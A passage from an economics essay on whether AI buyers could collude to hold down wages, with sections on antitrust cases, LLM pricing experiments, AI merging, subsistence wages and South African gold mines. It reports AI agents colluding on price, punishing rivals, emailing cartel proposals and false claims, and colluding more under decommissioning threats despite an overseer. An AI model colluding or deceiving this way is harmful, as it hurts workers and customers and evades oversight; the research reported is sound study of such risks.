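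The other threat is prosecution, which has become more serious. In April 2025 a federal jury convicted Eduardo Lopez, a home health care executive in Las Vegas, of conspiring to fix nurses' wages. It was the first wage-fixing case that American prosecutors had won at trial. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's employees, dividing up national markets and exchanging sensitive information. This was the Commission's first decision against a labor market cartel.

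Penalties have often been small compared with the harm. The Silicon Valley agreements cost workers an estimated $3.1 billion, and the companies paid $435 million to settle their claims, or about 14 cents for each dollar lost. The Justice Department broke up the cartel without punishing its members. A company that expected the same treatment would have little reason to avoid joining another cartel.

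The law is also much weaker against employers that never communicate. American courts let sellers watch and match each other's prices as long as they don't agree to do so. The legal scholar Donald Turner defended this approach in 1962, arguing that firms with the same costs may innocently charge the same price and that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors. Masur and Posner want courts to treat parallel wage-setting as illegal because they think employers can sustain it more easily than sellers can sustain parallel pricing. Turner's argument applies to wages too, since employers that hire similar workers for similar jobs may pay the same without coordination.

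Prosecution also requires a buyer that a court can punish. A fine or a prison sentence can deter a company and its managers, but it is unclear what would deter an AI system that bought labor on its own account. If courts could not punish such buyers, human sellers would have to rely on new buyers, a sudden jump in demand or cheating by its members to break up a cartel. None of these broke up the cartel in Liège in 38 years.

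## Would AI buyers collude more easily than firms run by people?

Programs that set prices often charge more than competing firms would, even when nobody told them to collude. In the few experiments where programs buy, some pay less than competing buyers would. But most of these programs don't seem to form a cartel, because nothing happens to one that cheats.

AI buyers could reach a joint price in three ways. They could agree on one by messaging each other. They could each learn from repeated dealings that low offers are profitable, which economists call tacit collusion. Or they could merge, or inspect each other's workings so closely that none could cheat. Researchers have run experiments on agreement and learning, but so far they have only argued that AI buyers could merge.

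### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two simple learning programs set the prices of two competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much each price is likely to earn, tries prices at random at first, and updates the table after every round. They settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They also punished each other for undercutting. Tran and Yu (2026) trained such programs in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and forced one to cut its price. The other cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that had cut first lost money.

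Such programs need a huge amount of practice, and *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that they stop colluding when they meet rivals they did not train with. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a newer learning method reaches collusive prices much faster, but only in some runs. There is some evidence from real markets too. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that margins at German gas stations rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

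Language models can set prices without this practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a copy of GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms and told it, in everyday language, to maximize long-run profit. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales, but the copies could not exchange messages. With a production cost of 1, competing firms would charge about 1.47 in this market, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

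With one set of instructions, the two copies together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. With another, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, the average price was 1.69. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the price averaged 1.79 and the firms captured 43% of the extra profit a monopolist would have earned.

The size of the effect depends on the model and on how a firm uses it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same gap between the two sets of instructions, but lower prices. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level.

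In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the models saw and how they set prices. Models that saw the full price history and named one price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved toward the competitive level when the models saw only a summary of past results and updated a range of prices every 25 rounds. This second setup is much cheaper to run, so an AI buyer that makes thousands of small purchases might well use it.

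### A threat or a mistake?

A price that favors buyers does not prove that they have formed a cartel. Suppose the two employers in the town each hire 100 people at $30 an hour, when competition would bring the wage to $36.67. Each may be holding back because it expects the other to retaliate if it hires more, or because it has not discovered that hiring more would be profitable. In the second case, a better-informed buyer can hire extra workers without starting a bidding war, and the low wage may not last long after that.

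*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows how such a mistake can arise. It studies programs that have no information about their competitors, not even that they exist, and record only what each of their own choices has earned. Suppose both employers in the town use the same program, which can hire either 100 or 133 people. If the program involves no randomness, the two copies always make the same choice. Each earns $2,000 an hour when both hire 100 and $1,778 when both hire 133, so both settle on 100. Neither ever hires 133 while the other hires 100, so neither records the $2,222 it would earn that way. Programs that keep trying random choices do record it, and in the long run they compete.

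Fish and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 kept prices high to avoid a price war. Its written plans sometimes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. When the researchers replaced a plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set a higher price. This shows that text about avoiding a price war raises the model's prices, but not that a price cut would have started one.

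In another test, the models were told that earlier profits are better than later ones. Impatience should weaken the threat of later retaliation, yet prices stayed the same. That result is hard to interpret, because a cartel of two can last even when its members are quite impatient.

Tran and Yu test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare its rival's next moves with those in the original. A rival that maximizes only its current profit would lower its own price by 29–44% of the cut anyway, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

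Of nine pricing agents built on language models without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others seem to have priced by rules of thumb. For example, when Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, six of seven agents changed their prices relative to the competitive level, though the scaling should have made no real difference.

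They also trained small models by trial and error against different rivals. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its own price high. When two copies of that model competed, they charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither copy reacted when the other cut its price, so either could profit by undercutting. A model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this model earned almost exactly the same profit as the first pair, and in four of nine training runs, a copy that cut its price by 10% lost money by doing so.

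A regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell these pairs apart, and the same would be true of wages. Better models might stop making the mistakes that now keep prices high, or they might learn to punish, as GPT-5.2 already does.

### Markets with several companies' models

Real AI buyers would probably run on models from different companies. Lee tested one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, trying each model alone, every pair and all four together, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Lee used the cheapest model each company offered and turned reasoning off or down to the minimum, so the results may not hold for stronger models. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

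| Models that set the four prices | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| All four | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The most collusive market had two Gemini firms and two Claude firms. Across all combinations, firms in mixed markets captured 31% of the possible extra profit, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. But when each firm used a different model, they captured almost none of it.

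Much of this looks like habit. Every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50, whoever their rivals were. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then mostly stopped changing. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini firms cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude firms 18%. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit for that round by about 70% and faced little punishment.

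Some of the habits reduced the firms' profits. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price froze at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative outcome. The GPT firms also lost money, because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

Gemini did the most to raise the price by charging the most, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Firms outside a cartel gain from it in the same way. A firm using Gemini that noticed this would have a reason to switch models.

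### When the programs are buyers

In theory, a buyer cartel lowers prices by buying less, just as a seller cartel raises them by selling less. In both cases, each member is tempted to trade more at the favorable price. Auctions allow a direct test of buyer collusion, since the bidders are buyers.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The winner paid its own bid. Competition should push the price almost to 1, but the average bid settled at 0.24. Adding a third bidder raised the price without ending the collusion.

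The low bids can be explained without either program punishing the other. When one program outbids the other, it learns to win by as little as possible, so after a burst of competition the two drift back toward low bids. When the winner paid the loser's bid instead, this drift disappeared and the programs competed. They also competed when the auctioneer told each of them the lowest bid that would have won, because a program could then see that its earlier, lower bid would now lose. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the low prices came from particular versions of Q-learning with identical bidders.

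GPT-4 bid low without first developing identical habits through long practice. Fish and colleagues ran a similar auction and did tell the bidders the lowest bid that would have won. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, which left the seller with about 77%. The seller received nearly 99% when the instructions mentioned instead that higher bids win more often. One sentence in an AI buyer's instructions, which the seller never sees, might likewise raise or lower the price a person receives by a fifth.

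Only one published experiment seems to have let learning programs set wages. *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023) simulates two firms that post tasks for workers who prefer different tasks. The wage would be 19.6 if the firms competed, but only 5.2, about a quarter as much, if they acted together to maximize their joint profit.

The outcome depended on whether the programs used experience replay, which means learning from a sample of their past experience. Programs that used it ended up close to the competitive wage in the vast majority of 100 runs. When Dawid and colleagues switched it off, so that the programs learned only from the latest round, wages fell well below the competitive level in every run and usually came close to 5.2. With four or five firms, even programs without experience replay paid close to the competitive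 wage.

The result was nearly the same on a simulated platform where firms could not see each other's wages. A program can hardly respond to a rival's raise that it can't detect, so the low wages probably came from how the programs learned, not from the threat of retaliation. Workers who earn 5.2 for this reason are still no better off than if the firms had conspired.

In Tran and Yu's other market, which is partly about buying, models traded an asset whose true value they knew. A trader that buys a lot raises the price it pays, much as an employer does by hiring, so a cartel of two traders would place orders a quarter smaller than competitors would. No untrained model punished a rival for trading more unless instructed to. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as theory predicts for competitors.

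The results on sellers may not carry over to buyers of human labor because workers, unlike items at auction, can turn down a low offer or look elsewhere. Employers also compete for workers across industries. Two cafés that agree on the price of coffee may control the local coffee market, but to hold down a server's wage they would also need the agreement of the shops and warehouses that could hire the same person.

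Starting points would also differ. Many models in these experiments seem to begin from a round number or a multiple of cost, which helps keep prices high. An AI buyer making a first offer for an hour of work has no cost to multiply. It might start from the usual wage for such work, the legal minimum or a fraction of what the work is worth to it, and these would lead to very different results. Nobody seems to have tested which one current models choose.

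### Agreements in messages

Language models can also discuss prices openly. For *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) created a market for metal with five AI sellers and five AI buyers. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, the sellers could send each other a message every round.

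Sellers that could message each other tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But fewer trades went through, and the sellers' total profit seems to have been lower, at about $451 instead of $613, although both figures are very uncertain.

Pressure from the chief executive had a larger effect. When a message threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep their profit margins healthy, the average price rose to $96.26. It stayed almost as high when the sellers also knew that an overseer was reading their messages. The researchers looked only for collusion among sellers, so the experiment does not show whether buyers under similar pressure would have held prices down.

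AI traders that talk about colluding do not always act on it. Tran and Yu let traders run by one small model exchange a message each round, and around 80% of the messages proposed acting together. None of the messages contained a threat, and no trader responded when another cheated.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer and more realistic simulation. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run café in Stockholm, had 13 models run competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year at a time. The instructions did not mention collusion or deception. Across 20 runs the models sent each other 2,583 emails, and the study classed 12.6% of them as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. False claims were the most common, but some emails explicitly proposed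 a cartel. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water.

The study treats emails about buying differently. If several businesses pool their orders to reach a supplier's minimum, it counts this as neutral. That makes sense, because pooling lets the supplier sell goods it otherwise wouldn't have sold, whereas a buyer cartel buys less. Likewise, two cafés that each need a cleaner for half a day might together offer someone a full day's work.

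But one conversation can lead to both, since the two cafés might go on to agree that neither will pay a cleaner more than $15 an hour. The study's two categories of collusion cover only coordination in selling, so its figures don't measure how often the models tried to cap what they paid. Auditors of AI buyers would have to check whether joint purchasing increases the amount bought and whether members remain free to offer more on their own.

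### Merging and verified promises

All these experiments involve separate systems that could cheat each other. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that advanced AI systems might avoid cheating by doing something like merging their utility functions, the numerical scores that describe each system's aims. Two systems could jointly build a successor that pursues a mix of their aims, check that it does, and hand it everything they own.

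Two AI systems could gain by merging into a single successor even if their aims differ. In the town, two competing employers earn $1,778 an hour each, while a single merged employer earns $4,000. The successor could spend $2,000 an hour on each system's aims, and neither system could cheat because neither would still exist as a separate buyer.

A less drastic version keeps the systems separate but lets each read the other's code. One system could then promise to pay no more than $30 if the other's code contains the same promise. Each would see any plan to cheat before it could succeed. People can't prove their intentions this way because nobody else can inspect their thoughts.

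The argument does not depend entirely on either method, because developers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution has produced, and some of them are probably much better at cooperating than people are. If cooperation brings an advantage, those designs should spread.

The weakest step is verification. The aims of today's language models are spread across billions of numbers in ways that researchers only partly understand, so another system can't simply read them and average them with its own. A model's statements about its intentions are not a reliable guide either. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, models with openly available weights wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but they did not retaliate. Future systems may have clearer aims, and a system that can prove its intentions would be a more attractive partner, but it would still have to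 show that the code it discloses is the code it runs.

Software also makes some kinds of cheating easier. A human employer would struggle to hire 100 people in secret, but an AI buyer could run a hidden copy of itself under another name and pay above the agreed wage. This would be simple for small online tasks but much harder for land or for work at a known site, where other cartel members could see who was using it.

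Even AI systems that trusted each other completely would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each could hold out for a larger share. The Hudson's Bay Company and its rival lost much of the value of their merger by holding out like this. AI systems might bargain better than the fur traders did, especially if they could show each other what they would do without a deal, but a system that expects to bargain has a reason to hide what it would do. A merger that left out a large rival could also cost its members money, as a cartel can when a buyer stays outside it.

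A single buyer could also emerge more simply. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a follow-up post, Dai suggested that one AI system, or copies of it, could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than any company owns today. Companies stay limited in size partly because their employees have different interests and are hard to coordinate. Copies that all served the same owner would have much less of this problem. They would not need readable aims or a treaty to buy as one, and their owner could be a human.

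This seems more likely than a merger of rivals, because developers already run many copies of the same model. But it requires common control. Copies that work for different firms have different goals, and Lee found that the same model can sustain high prices in one market and compete in another.

AI systems also seem unlikely to side with one another against people as a class. They may want very different things, and an AI system might find a human partner more useful than another AI system. Those that own property have a reason to support laws that protect everyone's property, since they could be the next to lose theirs. That reason is especially strong for older systems, which newer ones may overtake. These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would band together to seize what people own, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they would collude on price. A buyer cartel needs only a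 shared interest in paying less, and its members could keep the wage at $30 while respecting every property right in the town.

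## When does pay fall below what a person needs to live?

Pay can fall below what a person needs to live for two reasons. The work may be worth less than that to every buyer, or it may be worth enough but a buyer with market power pays less than it is worth. Competition among buyers solves only the second problem.

Suppose a full-time worker in the town with one employer needs $20 an hour for food, housing and energy. As before, the most willing worker would accept about $10, and each further worker wants 10 cents more than the last. About 100 people would therefore work for less than they need. Buyers that compete fully pay *v*, the value of an hour's work to them. A single buyer that posts one wage pays (10 + *v*) / 2.

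| Value of an hour's work | Pay with full competition | Pay with a single buyer | Who pays enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $30 | Both |
| $30 | $30 | $20 | Both, just barely for the single buyer |
| $24 | $24 | $17 | Only competing buyers |
| $16 | $16 | $13 | Neither |

Competition among buyers determines whether people can live on their pay only when an hour of work is worth between $20 and $30. If the work is worth $50 an hour, a single buyer pays $20 less than that, which is still enough to live on. If it is worth $16, full competition would raise pay by $3 an hour but leave workers $4 short of what they need.

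A second employer helps a good deal when the value of the work is in the middle range. If two employers compete on how many people to hire, pay reaches $20 once the work is worth $25. With four employers, the work only has to be worth $22.50.

The range is much wider if the buyer can pay each person the least they would accept. The 100 or so most willing workers then get less than $20 even when their work is worth $50. The same happens with one posted wage if everyone in town would accept $10.

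The value of the work may also change over time. If it started at $50 and fell by 10% a year, the wage paid by a single buyer would drop below subsistence after about five years and the competitive wage after about nine. Competition would give people nearly four more years to find another income.

### What will human work be worth?

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, January 2025) puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and jobs that don't exist yet. The argument assumes competitive labor markets, so it leaves out buyer power.

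Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, in which *A* is the level of technology, *L* the amount of labor and *K* the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings:

output = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

The competitive wage is what one more unit of labor adds to output:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*<sup>*a* − 1</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

Because *a* is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage if nothing else changes. An AI system that can do any job counts as more labor. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AI increases the supply of labor tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it started.

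The short-run danger is that AI workers multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. Barnett accepts that AI might also improve technology fast enough to keep wages rising for many years.

The long-run argument adds inputs that investment can't increase, such as land. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labor and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, the wage falls by 21%, and technology has to improve by 26% to make up for it. A thousandfold increase only halves the wage. With these numbers, modest technical progress could hold off the decline for a long time, so the pessimistic conclusion requires progress to end eventually. Barnett argues that it must, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply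 productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended toward subsistence but could not stay below it for long, because people died, labor became scarcer and pay recovered. AI workers would remove that protection, since they could keep multiplying as long as their work paid for their energy and upkeep. If those cost less than a person's food, the wage could settle below what a human needs to live.

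*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy result from a similar starting point. As computing capacity grows without limit, wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Suppose replacing an accountant for an hour takes 10 units of computing capacity, and each unit could produce $3 worth of goods elsewhere. Hiring the accountant frees up $30 worth of computing, so competing buyers pay $30 an hour. Some jobs may stay entirely human, but they pay less than the cost of replacing the worker, because someone would automate them if they paid more.

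Cheaper chips don't necessarily lower this wage, because the wage depends on what the computing could produce elsewhere. Better software doesn't necessarily lower it either. If software became twice as efficient at everything, replacing the accountant would take 5 units of computing instead of 10, but each unit would produce twice as much elsewhere, so the wage would stay at $30. If software became twice as efficient only at accounting, the wage would fall by nearly half.

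In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI, even though labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. A representative group of workers could always withdraw and produce things as they did before AI, so they would stay in the AI economy only if it paid them at least as much in total. Individual wages can still fall, and someone whose last scarce skill becomes easy to automate can suddenly lose much of their pay.

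If production requires land or other scarce resources, workers who withdraw have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee for wages then fails. Total income from wages and land would still rise, but that is little help to a worker who owns no land. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage, while Barnett expects these resources to eventually become the binding limit. Both assume that AI can do every job, but this disagreement about resources matters more for their conclusions.

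Being able to withdraw would matter even more if there were only one AI buyer. Restrepo assumes that buyers compete, and a single buyer could pay the accountant much less than $30. But if people could still make a decent living by trading among themselves, the buyer would have to offer at least what they could earn that way.

### Are people and AI interchangeable?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects that Barnett treats AI and human labor as perfect substitutes. Perfect substitution requires AI to replace people at the same ratio in every job, which is a stronger condition than AI being better at everything. If one AI system replaces ten programmers, it must also replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes, and people differ from AI much more than they differ from each other.

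When two kinds of labor are imperfect substitutes, more of one makes the other more productive, because each can specialize. A person who takes over a task that AI does relatively badly frees AI for tasks it does well. Tabarrok admits that this does not guarantee higher wages. The price of what people produce may fall faster than their output rises.

The case for good wages therefore depends on two further claims. The first is that better technology and more capital should raise what a person can produce, as tractors did for farmers. The second is that people who own AI systems will have more money and will spend some of it on things other people make or do. When a product becomes nearly free, people tend to spend the savings on whatever is still expensive, such as restaurant meals and health care.

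Restrepo doubts that a human touch will protect many jobs. Few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. A preference for human therapists or waiters may mean only that AI needs more computing to satisfy the customer. A stronger reason to think those jobs will last is that the computing may be worth more in other uses.

Tabarrok's argument would be weaker if robots matched human physical abilities while AI brought little other progress, since people would lose their relative advantage without getting much richer. It would also be weaker if AI systems owned much of the wealth, because AI buyers that spend for their own ends might have no use for human waiters.

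### Comparative advantage and the horses

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, and this is a common reply to fears about wages. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. Two parties can gain by specializing in this way and trading, even if one of them is better at everything. But comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the weaker party earns.

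In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia, which makes both faster, needs 26 hours of labor, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

Now suppose that Sylvania's people need all this food to survive and can work at most 40 hours. Trade still saves them five hours, but getting the food takes more than 40 hours even with trade, so they starve. Comparative advantage guarantees that they do better with trade than without it, but not that they get enough to live on.

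Horses are the usual example. The number of horses in the United States fell from around 20 million in the 1910s to about 4.5 million in 1959, as cars and tractors replaced them. Horses presumably always had a comparative advantage over engines in some job. But, as Yudkowsky puts it, it is "not always profitable to pay horses enough hay". If that job earned $8 a day and the horse cost $10 a day to keep, the owner would not keep it.

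Tabarrok thinks people are in a much better position than horses were. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly every task, so horses gained little from specializing. Horses also couldn't drive tractors, move into new occupations or own the engines, and people spent the money that engines saved on things no horse could provide.

Horses also never agreed to work for their owners and could not leave. The theory of comparative advantage is about parties who can refuse to trade and live on what they produce themselves. People can refuse, and they can also vote, own property and draw pensions. These differences are good reasons to expect that what happened to horses will not happen to people, but most of them protect people's incomes or rights rather than their wages.

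### Why would anyone accept less than they need?

Some people accept low pay because the alternative is worse, like the worker who took $26 a day when odd jobs paid only $25. Others don't need the pay to live on. A student or a retired person might hold a sign for $5 an hour because a parent or a pension covers the rent. That does them no harm, but if enough people do this, a buyer can fill every job at $5, and someone who has to live on the pay can't compete.

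For migrant workers, the other income often comes from a family farm. Suppose a family needs $20 a day. Its land yields $12 a day if the father stays and $9 if he leaves to work in a mine. Any mine wage above $3 a day makes the family better off. At $5, the family has $14 a day, which is $2 more than if he stayed but still $6 less than it needs.

If erosion then halves the harvest, the land yields $6 with him and $4.50 without him, so he will leave for any wage above $1.50. He will accept a lower wage than before even though his family needs a higher one.

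The mine benefits from this only if it has buyer power. If several mines had to compete to hire him, his wage would follow the value of his work, and the harvest would be extra income for his family.

### The gold mines of South Africa

South Africa's gold mines had that power for decades. Around 1900 their association, the Chamber of Mines, set up a joint organization to recruit Black workers in Mozambique and farther north. In 1912 it added a second for South Africa and its nearest neighbors. For many years, the Chamber also capped the average wage each mine could pay Black workers.

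Some mines cheated by quietly offering extra payments in kind, according to Murphy's *Calm, Objective*, a review of the economist Francis Wilson's history of the mines. The other mines largely tolerated this because it raised costs more slowly than open bidding over wages would have.

Wilson calculated real wages from the Chamber's own annual reports. At 1938 prices, a Black miner earned 72 rand a year in 1911 and 71 rand in 1966, according to Daily Maverick's *A heart on fire, with a mind on ice*. Wilson was afraid he had made a mistake, so he first published the figures in a magazine, where he hoped few people would notice them. The magazine put them on its cover, and the Chamber did not dispute them.

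Over nearly the same period, white miners' pay rose from 11.7 times that of Black miners to 20.1 times. Since Black miners' real pay was flat, white miners' real pay must have grown by roughly 70%, so the mines had gains to share. According to the publisher's summary of the 2011 reissue of Wilson's *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969* (1972), collusion among the mining groups kept Black wages low, and white miners' bargaining power won them all the benefits of higher productivity.

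The cartel could not have done this alone. White miners had unions and a legal monopoly on many skilled jobs. The Chamber refused to recognize Black miners' unions, and when the miners went on strike in 1946, the authorities forced some of them back to work at bayonet point.

The state also protected the cartel from competing employers. From the 1930s, growing factories wanted the same workers, and Murphy notes that this competition would normally have ended the collusion. But the pass laws, which restricted where Black South Africans could live and work, kept many of these workers out of factory jobs. The government sent unemployed people from the towns back to the countryside, where the mines could recruit them. The mines also recruited farther away, where they did not have to compete with South African factories.

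Pay began to rise only in the mid-1970s. Until 1973 most miners came from other countries. Then a plane crash killed scores of Malawian miners, and a 1974 coup in Lisbon led to Mozambique's independence. Both events disrupted the supply of foreign workers. The timing suggests that access to these workers had helped hold wages down. But the price of gold also rose steeply in those years, which made the miners' work more valuable.

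### Did farming subsidize the mines?

The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that South Africa's mines could pay so little because miners' families met part of the household's needs themselves. Most South African miners left their families in the reserves, the rural areas set aside for Black people, where the families grew food, raised the next generation of workers and looked after the sick and the old. A mine could therefore pay enough to support one man rather than a household. Beinart's collection *Segregation and Apartheid* reprints Wolpe's article.

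The Chamber of Mines said much the same to a government commission in 1944. It explained that it could hire unskilled workers for less than other industries paid only if they went home after each contract. Otherwise, it said, they would lose their income from farming and settle near the mines, where they would need more money.

By then the reserves were already failing. A government commission had warned in 1932 of malnutrition, very low yields and soil erosion. Another reported in 1948 that nearly a third of families in the Ciskei, one of the reserves, had no land for crops. Around 1970, according to Murphy, farming in the reserves could meet only about half of a family's needs. Wolpe thought apartheid was partly a response to this decline, with the state using force to keep labor cheap as the farms supported workers less.

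We would expect flat wages alongside failing farms if the mines had strong buyer power. A mine that only had to beat its workers' next best option could leave pay where it was as harvests shrank, while one that had to keep their families fed would have raised it.

But Wolpe's evidence for the collapse of farming is uneven. Simkins's *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969* set out to test it and quotes the harvest figures Wolpe used. The maize crop fell from 3.7 million bags in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1936, then recovered to 3.0 million in 1939. These figures look at least as much like a run of bad harvests as a permanent decline.

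Anthropologists who studied rural households in Lesotho and in the Transkei, another reserve, in the 1970s found that families with more income from wages also farmed more successfully, because wages paid for livestock and other farming needs. White (2025), in *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology*, argues that this does not refute Wolpe, who had dated the decline of the farming subsidy to the 1940s. By the 1970s, mine wages may have been subsidizing farming instead.

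Other historians object that Wolpe gives the mines too much credit for creating the system. Beinart's collection describes chiefs who sent young men to work and wanted a share of their earnings, and communities that tried to make sure the men came back. Men also had an interest in keeping women at home to run the farms. These criticisms affect the explanation of how migrant labor began more than why it was cheap. The Chamber's statement is good evidence that mine owners believed in the subsidy, but it doesn't show how large the subsidy was.

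Miners on the same wage also differed in how much they needed it. Many of those from Mozambique and farther north could live off their land and went to the mines to improve their standard of living, while many South Africans went because their families would otherwise have starved.

### Employers who need healthy workers

A hungry worker gets less done, so an employer may pay more than it has to. Suppose a laborer paid $10 a day is too weak to dig more than 2 meters of ditch. At $20 he eats properly and digs 8 meters, and at $30 he digs 10. At these three wages, a meter of ditch costs the employer $5.00, $2.50 and $3.00 respectively. The most profitable wage is $20, even if the laborer would accept $10 and has no other offer.

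Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray showed in 1986 that this does not protect everyone. Suppose another laborer has a small plot that provides $8 worth of food a day. He can eat just as well on a wage of $12, which brings the cost of a meter down to $1.50, so employers hire laborers with land first. Someone without land can't win the job by offering to work for less, because on lower pay he would be too weak to do it. In their model, people without land can remain unemployed and malnourished even when employers compete fully, and giving them land can increase total output.

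In practice, this effect probably sets a very low minimum for pay. In rural Maharashtra, in western India, Shankar Subramanian and Angus Deaton found in 1996 that the calories needed for a day's activity cost less than 5% of a day's wage. The most productive wage also doesn't have to cover rent, children or old age. South Africa's mines fed workers in the compounds where they lived, which ensured that the food gave them energy for mining and didn't go to their families.

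To benefit from paying workers enough to eat well, a buyer also has to keep them long enough for the food to make them stronger. That takes weeks, so a buyer that hires someone for ten minutes gains almost nothing from it. If workers sell their labor to a different buyer each day, each buyer would rather leave the expense to the others. A single AI buyer that hired the same people for years would have more reason to keep them healthy than many rivals that each hired them once.

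That reason disappears if the buyer can easily find someone else. RentAHuman has a large surplus of workers, so a buyer there could choose someone who was already well fed. If a robot can do the job, the buyer doesn't need a healthy person.

### When wages stop buying food

People can also starve while their pay in dollars or rupees stays the same or rises. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that famines often happen because some people can no longer afford food, not because there is too little of it. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, though Sen estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

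Wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than rural wages. By 1943 a farm laborer's pay bought only about a third as much grain as before the war. Barbers and fishermen suffered too, because their customers spent what they had on rice. Sharecroppers, who received part of the harvest, fared better than laborers paid in cash. Some later researchers think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures suggest, but a shortage alone would not explain why these groups suffered so much more than others.

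In the town, a similar rise in prices would make competition between buyers more important. Suppose the cost of living rises from $20 an hour to $28, perhaps because AI systems are bidding for the same land and electricity, while people's minimums stay the same. A single buyer would then pay enough to live on only if it valued the work at $46 or more, up from $30. If the work was worth between $28 and $46, people could live on their pay only if buyers competed, and that range is nearly twice as wide as before.

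Sen also asked why the unemployed in rich countries don't starve, although many of them have nothing to sell that anyone will buy. He credited social security payments, which protect people even when their work has no market value, rather than high average incomes.

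## What changes when the thing sold is land or energy?

Competition between AI buyers would enrich people who own land or power plants, but it could make everyone else poorer by raising the price of food, housing and electricity. Unlike labor, land can be sold only once, and a single buyer can push its price down and still get nearly all of it. AI systems may also want land long after they stop needing human work.

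### A fixed amount of land

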